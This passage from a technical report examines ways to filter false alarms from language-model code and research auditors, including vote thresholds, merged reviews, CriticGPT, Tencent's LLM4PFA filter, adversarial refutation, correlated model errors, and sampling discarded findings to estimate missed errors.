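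No one has measured a lower limit. To find one, researchers would have to give reviewers audits with different shares of false findings and count both the true findings they dismissed and the false ones they accepted. None of the experiments on code or research did this. Tufano and colleagues came closest by including a perfect review, but it contained no false findings, so it could not show whether people would have caught one.

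A deeper problem with the idea of a range is that flags and passes don't become trustworthy together. When errors are rare, most of a noisy auditor's flags are wrong but nearly all of its passes are right, so a reviewer could learn to dismiss the flags and accept the passes. Reviewers would be just as tempted to accept the passes if there were fewer false alarms, so adjusting the false-alarm rate won't keep them checking.

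A team worried about alert fatigue in its research audits has to rely mainly on evidence from other fields. Probability matching, the loss of trust in an alarm's silence and the tendency to miss rare targets were all found in laboratory tasks with alarms or images, and the evidence that people abandon noisy tools comes from software companies. Experiments have directly shown that a model's review drew developers towards the lines it mentioned but did not make their reviews faster, and that an audit agent helped a few researchers find planted errors. Nobody in these experiments used an auditor for months, and contempt or complacency may take that long to develop.

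A team can measure some of this on its own reviewers by occasionally inserting a false finding and a faulty item marked as passed, then recording what happens to each. A reviewer who forwards the false finding is not checking flags, and one who never questions the faulty item is not checking passes. The team would have to keep the test items rare enough to add little work, and remove them before anyone changed the code in response.

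## Ways to remove false alarms before a person sees them, and what they cost

A team can filter an auditor's findings before a reviewer reads them. Nearly every filter also removes some findings that point to real errors, and nobody will notice they are missing without checking.

### Thresholds and votes

The simplest filter is the rule that turns findings into flags, such as "at least one BLOCKER". Dong compared several rules and auditors on the general-purpose programs discussed earlier (110 defective and 150 correct).

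| Auditor and rule (BLOCKER findings only) | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Precision if 5% were defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading | 10.7% | 4.5% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, any of eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, at least two of eight readings | 14.5% | 7.3% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, any of eight, with one added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% | 8% |
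| Three models, any of twenty readings | 48.2% | 36.0% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, any of four readings | 32.7% | 10.7% | 14% |

Dong does not report the 4.5% or the two-of-eight row, but both follow from other published figures. The last column is a calculation for a more realistic share of defective programs.

Recall varies almost sixfold across the table, while precision stays between 7% and 14%. Flagging a program on any vote catches more errors, but it also adds false positives at a nearly constant rate. From the second reading to the eighth, recall rose about 1.7 points for each extra point of false positives. The eighth reading still added 1.9 points of recall, so more readings would probably have caught more errors.

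The added instruction told the auditor to find what the visible tests do not cover. It doubled recall and caught more defects than pooling three models, at about the same false-positive rate. But the extra flags did not clearly lead to better code. In a smaller experiment, the generator revised each program once after an audit. With the instruction, the revised programs passed the hidden tests 5.4 points more often (95% interval −0.9 to 12.1).

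A majority vote across several readings keeps what the auditor reports consistently and drops what it reports occasionally, whether or not the report is correct. If a single reading flags a certain program with probability q, at least one of three independent readings flags it with probability 1 − (1 − q)³, and at least two do with probability 3q² − 2q³. For a program that the auditor flags one time in five, the chance of a report is 49% if one flag is enough and 10% if two are required. For a program that it flags four times in five, the chances are 99% and 90%.

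In Dong's test, GPT-5.6 Terra read each program eight times. It flagged 33 defective programs at least once, 17 of them only once. It also flagged 24 correct programs, about 13 of them only once. Requiring two votes would therefore have roughly halved both the catches and the false alarms. Reading each program twice and accepting any flag would have given about the same result with a quarter as many readings. Dong does not report results for a strict majority of five votes in eight, but the same counts imply that it would have caught at most 15 of the 110 defective programs, a recall of 14%.

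Severity grades are another threshold. When only findings graded BLOCKER counted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 3.6% of the defective programs over eight readings. When any finding counted, it flagged 59.1%, but its false-positive rate also rose tenfold. A team that discards everything below BLOCKER may therefore lose most of what such an auditor finds. Dong also tried giving this model a rule for grading its findings, but recall rose by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

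### Merging several reviews

In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) merged several reviews of the same code change instead of taking a yes-or-no vote. A language model read the reviews, kept the points it judged valid, discarded the ones it judged wrong and wrote a single report. They tested this on 1,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. Half had problems that human reviewers had pointed out, and the other half had no recorded problems.

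Merging raised F1 by up to 43.67%, which is almost certainly a relative gain. The best single review tool had an F1 of 19.4%, with 16.7% precision, 23.2% recall and about 1.1 false positives per pull request. A relative gain of 43.67% would raise that F1 to only about 28%. F1 can also rise because more problems are found rather than because false alarms are removed, so a higher F1 doesn't necessarily mean less work for a reviewer.

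As with SPOT, the precision figures are probably too low, because valid comments about unrecorded problems count as false alarms. Zeng and colleagues reduced this risk by removing pull requests in which later fixes revealed bugs, but some unrecorded problems must remain.

Adding more material did not reduce false positives. A tool that put raw static analysis output into the prompt averaged 6.2 per pull request, compared with 1.9 for a plain prompt. Another, which had two agents debate the change, averaged 2.6. All of these tools ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison between designs is more useful now than the rates.

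### CriticGPT's adjustable list

OpenAI had already built an auditor with an adjustable threshold in 2024. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that they trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and ranked different critiques of it. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. For each piece of code, the system then generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

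reward score + length modifier × number of comments

Raising the length modifier favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. Operators can therefore choose the balance between missed bugs and false alarms without retraining the model. McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance was best for their own purpose of producing better training data.

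Contractors also edited critiques written by CriticGPT, deleting comments more often than they added them. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those from people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own. People working alone invented even fewer bugs, because the contractors missed some of the model's mistakes when editing.

McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic where serious problems were rare, on ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers. The critic was clearly finding some problems, but about three quarters of its reports did not lead to a large downgrade. Some of the downgrades may have come from persuasive critiques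 rather than real faults.

### A second model that judges each warning

A separate model can also judge findings one at a time. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 433 warnings from the static analyser that Tencent runs on its advertising software. Tencent's developers and reviewers had already judged 105 of the warnings real and 328 false.

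The best method, LLM4PFA, tries to determine whether the program can ever reach the reported failure. Static analysis first extracts the conditions that must hold for a bad value to get from its source to the line where it would do harm. A language model then reads the surrounding code and assesses whether those conditions can all hold at once. If they can't, the filter discards the warning. Du and colleagues ran each case three times and took the majority answer.

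The counts below follow from their published rates.

| Filter | Real bugs kept | Real bugs discarded | False warnings left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 105 | 0 | 328 | – |
| Plain prompt, Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 18 | 243 | 0.40 |
| LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 92 | 13 | 19 | 0.93 |
| LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 79 | 26 | 6 | 0.93 |
| Discard every warning | 0 | 105 | 0 | 0.76 |

Accuracy is a poor way to choose between these filters. The two versions of LLM4PFA have the same accuracy, but the GPT-4o version discards twice as many real bugs. One older method in the study discarded every warning and still had an accuracy of 0.76.

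The time saved per real bug lost is a better guide. At ten minutes per warning, checking all 433 takes 72 hours. Filtering with Claude Opus 4 leaves 111 warnings, which take under 19 hours to check, so the team saves about four hours for each real bug it loses. Switching to GPT-4o saves about four more hours in total but loses 13 more bugs. Few teams would accept losing a real bug to save about 20 minutes.

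The filter may lose real bugs most often in complicated code, where a person would also struggle to find them unaided. The warnings that every method misjudged were in functions with, on average, 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than the dataset average. Du and colleagues also excluded warnings that reviewers could not settle or that lacked context, so the filter would probably face harder cases in daily use than in the test.

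Recall with LLM4PFA ranged from 75% to 88% across four models, below the 90% that Tencent expects. Du and colleagues reasonably suggest using the filter to replace one of Tencent's two rounds of manual review rather than both. They also state that the model's explanations cut the time to check a warning from about ten minutes to about three, even when an explanation contained mistakes. However, they don't describe a timing experiment to support the three-minute figure, and the ten-minute figure comes from interviews with five employees. A reviewer who relies on a mistaken explanation may also save time but reach the wrong conclusion.

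In the earlier example of a research audit covering 1,000 experiments, 5% of them faulty, one reading produced 219 flags, of which 31 were correct. A filter that performed as well as LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 would leave about 38 flags, 27 of them correct. Precision would rise from 14% to about 71%, and checking time would fall from 36 hours to about six and a half. The filter would also discard about four correct flags, or one for every eight hours saved. This is only an illustration, because memory bugs in C++ follow far more regular patterns than mistakes in research.

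### Adversarial refutation

Tencent's filter asked a model for a verdict. Refutation instead gives a model the job of proving a finding wrong, as the second auditor in ReproBridge did. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, applied a more elaborate version to suspected defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. Candidates passed through four stages:

1. One agent argues that the flaw is real and two argue that it is not. The two opponents see the claim but not the first agent's reasoning. A single refutation based on the code is enough to reject the candidate.
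2. Two advocates and three opponents repeat the argument. Some of them know the history of the discussion and others start fresh.
3. An agent tries to demonstrate the flaw by running code, and opponents challenge its severity rating.
4. A model from a different family reviews a short summary and looks for mistakes that the first family shares.

Over 31 days, the process rejected about 135 of 171 candidates, or 79%. The first stage rejected about 63% of what it received, and the second rejected about 42% of the rest. These figures are one person's retrospective estimates and are slightly inconsistent, because the first two stages would account for all 135 rejections, yet Agarwal credits about five to the different model family. On the two projects that used the final version of the procedure, it rejected 25 of 30 candidates.

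The findings that remained after filtering were often good. Agarwal counts at least 36 outcomes across the whole project, including four security flaws that received CVE identifiers, eight merged security fixes that did not, and several accepted corrections to the C++ standard. The models cost about $250, excluding the researcher's time. Acceptance by outside maintainers is stronger evidence than another model's approval, but some of the 36 were minor editorial corrections and others were still under review.

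A high rejection rate doesn't show that the rejections were right, and at least one was wrong. The agents unanimously rejected an overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a 174 MB file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. An agent with a different task later found a 4.8 KB trigger, and the flaw received a CVE identifier. The finding survived only because a person overrode the process. Agarwal did not measure recall, so the other rejected candidates may include more real flaws.

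### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Agents made the opposite mistake with OpenSSL when they reported that an attacker could decrypt messages by sending altered copies and watching how the software reacted, a known attack called a Bleichenbacher padding oracle. They assumed that if an altered message happened to have valid padding, OpenSSL would recover the real encryption key and respond differently. In fact it would recover a wrong key, and the message would fail a later integrity check, which looks the same to the attacker as invalid padding.

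Ten dedicated reviewer agents, including one running a more capable model, all confirmed the reported flaw. A fresh agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker would learn nothing, and the report was a false alarm that all ten reviewers had missed. Agarwal made testing a required stage afterwards. Agarwal also writes that more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw. That many took part in the project, but the detailed account describes ten explicit confirmations, so ten is the safer figure.

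Agreement among reviewers is convincing when their mistakes are independent. At the rates Dong measured on scientific code, one flag multiplies the odds of an error by about 3.1. If 5% of experiments are faulty, five independent flags would raise the chance of an error to about 94%. If the five reviewers always made the same mistakes, five flags would be no stronger evidence than one, and the chance would be 14%. The vote count is the same in both cases, so a team can't tell from it which figure applies.

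Language models learn from similar data, and their mistakes overlap. Agarwal cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater among more capable models, so switching to them may not solve the problem. Agents also influence each other when they share a conversation or a summary.

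An endorsement is particularly weak evidence if models tend to approve what they are shown. Agarwal reports that *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that model judges recognised 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Such a judge approves more than three quarters of invalid outputs, so its approval multiplies the odds that an output is valid by less than 1.3.

Adding a reviewer from a different model family helps somewhat. In libfuse, a file-system library, OpenAI's Codex found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude models had approved. Objections are also easier to use than approvals, because a specific objection can be tested. But even a unanimous objection can be wrong, as in the lcms2 case.

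### Proof by running something

Some findings can be checked by running code, without a vote. An auditor that reports a failing function can supply an input and the expected result. Ordinary code can then run the function on that input and keep the finding only if the actual result differs. This removes findings that are too vague to test and those that the program's behaviour contradicts.

In a new set of eight readings that Dong ran, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 20 of the 150 correct general-purpose programs. Another model extracted the inputs mentioned in the findings, and Dong ran both the flagged program and the benchmark's reference solution on them. Nine flags yielded no valid input, and in nine more the two programs agreed on every input. A filter that required a demonstrated difference would have removed those 18 flags. The experiment covered only correct programs, so it does not measure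 how many flags for real bugs the filter would remove.

A team auditing new research also has no reference solution, so someone has to decide what the right output is. If a model decides, the test can be wrong. To screen out wrong tests, Dong kept a failure only when a majority of independently generated tests also failed the program. About 12% of the remaining failures still came from wrong tests, against a target of 2%. Generating more tests had the same problem as asking more reviewers.

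A test can also measure the wrong thing. One of Agarwal's demonstrations seemed to confirm a leak in the encryption library wolfSSL, but it had measured its own calculation instead of the library. So the reviewer still has to read the test, although reading a short test is usually quicker than following an argument about the whole program.

Rerunning the code provides the equivalent proof for a reported result. In Dong's study of results packages, comparing the rerun's output with the report caught 70 of the 74 faulty packages, including at least 21 of the 25 consistent fabrications that the tracing script had missed. The four missed packages had outputs close to zero. The comparison treated numbers as equal if their absolute difference was tiny, so a large relative error could pass. Teams can fix this by choosing a tolerance suited to the size of each result.

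A rerun only tests whether the report matches the code. If the code computes the wrong quantity, the rerun will reproduce the error. Tracing a number to its source proves even less, since it only shows that the files agree. These checks give very few false alarms because they are narrow, but they miss every error outside their scope.

Many research errors have no executable proof:

- **Poor design.** Code can show that the same patient appears in both the training and the test data. It can't show that a control group was badly chosen or that a benchmark fails to measure what the authors claim.
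- **Overstated conclusions.** Every number in a paper may be correct while the text draws too much from them.
- **Choices made after seeing the results.** The final files look the same whether a researcher set a cutoff for outliers before or after looking at the data. A complete log of the work may settle this, but a rerun won't.
- **Unclear instructions.** Two models rated the 57 defective programs that three auditors had all missed, and they agreed that in 44 cases the task description did not determine the right answer.

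Other errors are impractical to prove because the proof would require private data or repeating a training run that took several weeks. GitHub can demand a working proof from people who report security flaws, because an attack either works or doesn't. A research team that applied the same rule to every finding would stop hearing about weak designs and unsupported conclusions. It could instead require proof only for the kinds of error that allow it, and mark the rest as unproved before sending them to a reviewer. Agarwal's procedure similarly let well-argued candidates go forward provisionally without a successful demonstration.

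### What the reviewer receives

The layout of the findings that remain after filtering affects how long they take to read. Each finding should include a one-sentence claim, the file and lines, the quoted evidence and the result of any test. It also helps to include what would refute the claim, such as a preprocessing step elsewhere in the code that removes duplicates, so the reviewer can check for that first.

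A team can also rank the findings by expected value per minute of checking, using its own records of how often similar findings proved correct. Auditors' severity grades are an unreliable basis for ranking, since opponents in Agarwal's project lowered the severity score in 8 of 9 measured cases. The team could show the first three findings by default and the others after a click. In the CRBugBench results, the first three findings contained most of the known bugs that the best auditor caught.

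Dismissals are worth recording too, whether a person or a filter made them. Tencent's developers write down why they consider a warning false, and a second reviewer checks each dismissal. A research team could store the finding, the reason and the version of the code, then suppress the same finding until the relevant lines change. Recording the reason also helps people spot a dismissal that should be reversed. In the lcms2 case, the agents had rejected the flaw because of the size of the file, so anyone who found a smaller file that triggered it would know to reconsider the decision.

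These records also show how often reviewers dismiss findings under each rule, so a team can apply a limit like Google's 10%. Before removing a noisy rule, the team should check whether the rule has caught serious errors. If it has, the team might narrow the rule's wording or run it only on important experiments.

### Checking what nobody flagged

All of these measures make the reviewer's list look better, even when they discard real errors. To find out how many errors it is losing, a team has to check some of the findings that a filter discarded and some of the items that the auditor passed.

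Discarded findings are quicker to check because each comes with a location and a description of the problem. Tencent's filter, using Claude Opus 4, discarded 322 warnings, 13 of which were real bugs. Checking a random sample of 50 at ten minutes each would take a little over eight hours. The sample would contain two real bugs on average, but it would have about a one in nine chance of containing none, so one sample with no real bugs is only modest reassurance.

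Checking passed items is slower and less conclusive. The earlier auditor, with 61.7% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate, passes 964 of 1,000 experiments, including 19 faulty ones. If a reviewer checks 100 of the 964 at random and finds two faulty ones, the best estimate is that the auditor missed 19, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 68. Since the auditor caught 31, its recall could be from about 31% to 93%. One sample like this would reveal only a drastic failure, so a team should keep sampling and combine the results over several months, provided that the auditor and its instructions stay the same.

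Sampling high-stakes experiments more heavily makes sense, as long as the sample also includes other experiments. The team then has to weight the two groups by their size when it estimates the total number of missed errors. It should also record whether the auditor never noticed each missed error or a filter discarded it. Loosening the filter may recover errors similar to the discarded ones without asking the auditor for more findings, but it won't help with errors the auditor never noticed.

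For quicker feedback, a team can keep a collection of confirmed past errors and rerun the whole audit on them whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a filter. Real errors are better for this than planted ones, which Dong's auditor caught far more easily. The collection will still lean towards errors that the auditor can find, unless the team adds errors found in other ways, such as through a failed replication or a colleague's question. A sudden drop in the number caught is a good reason to reverse the change, even if reviewers prefer the shorter list.
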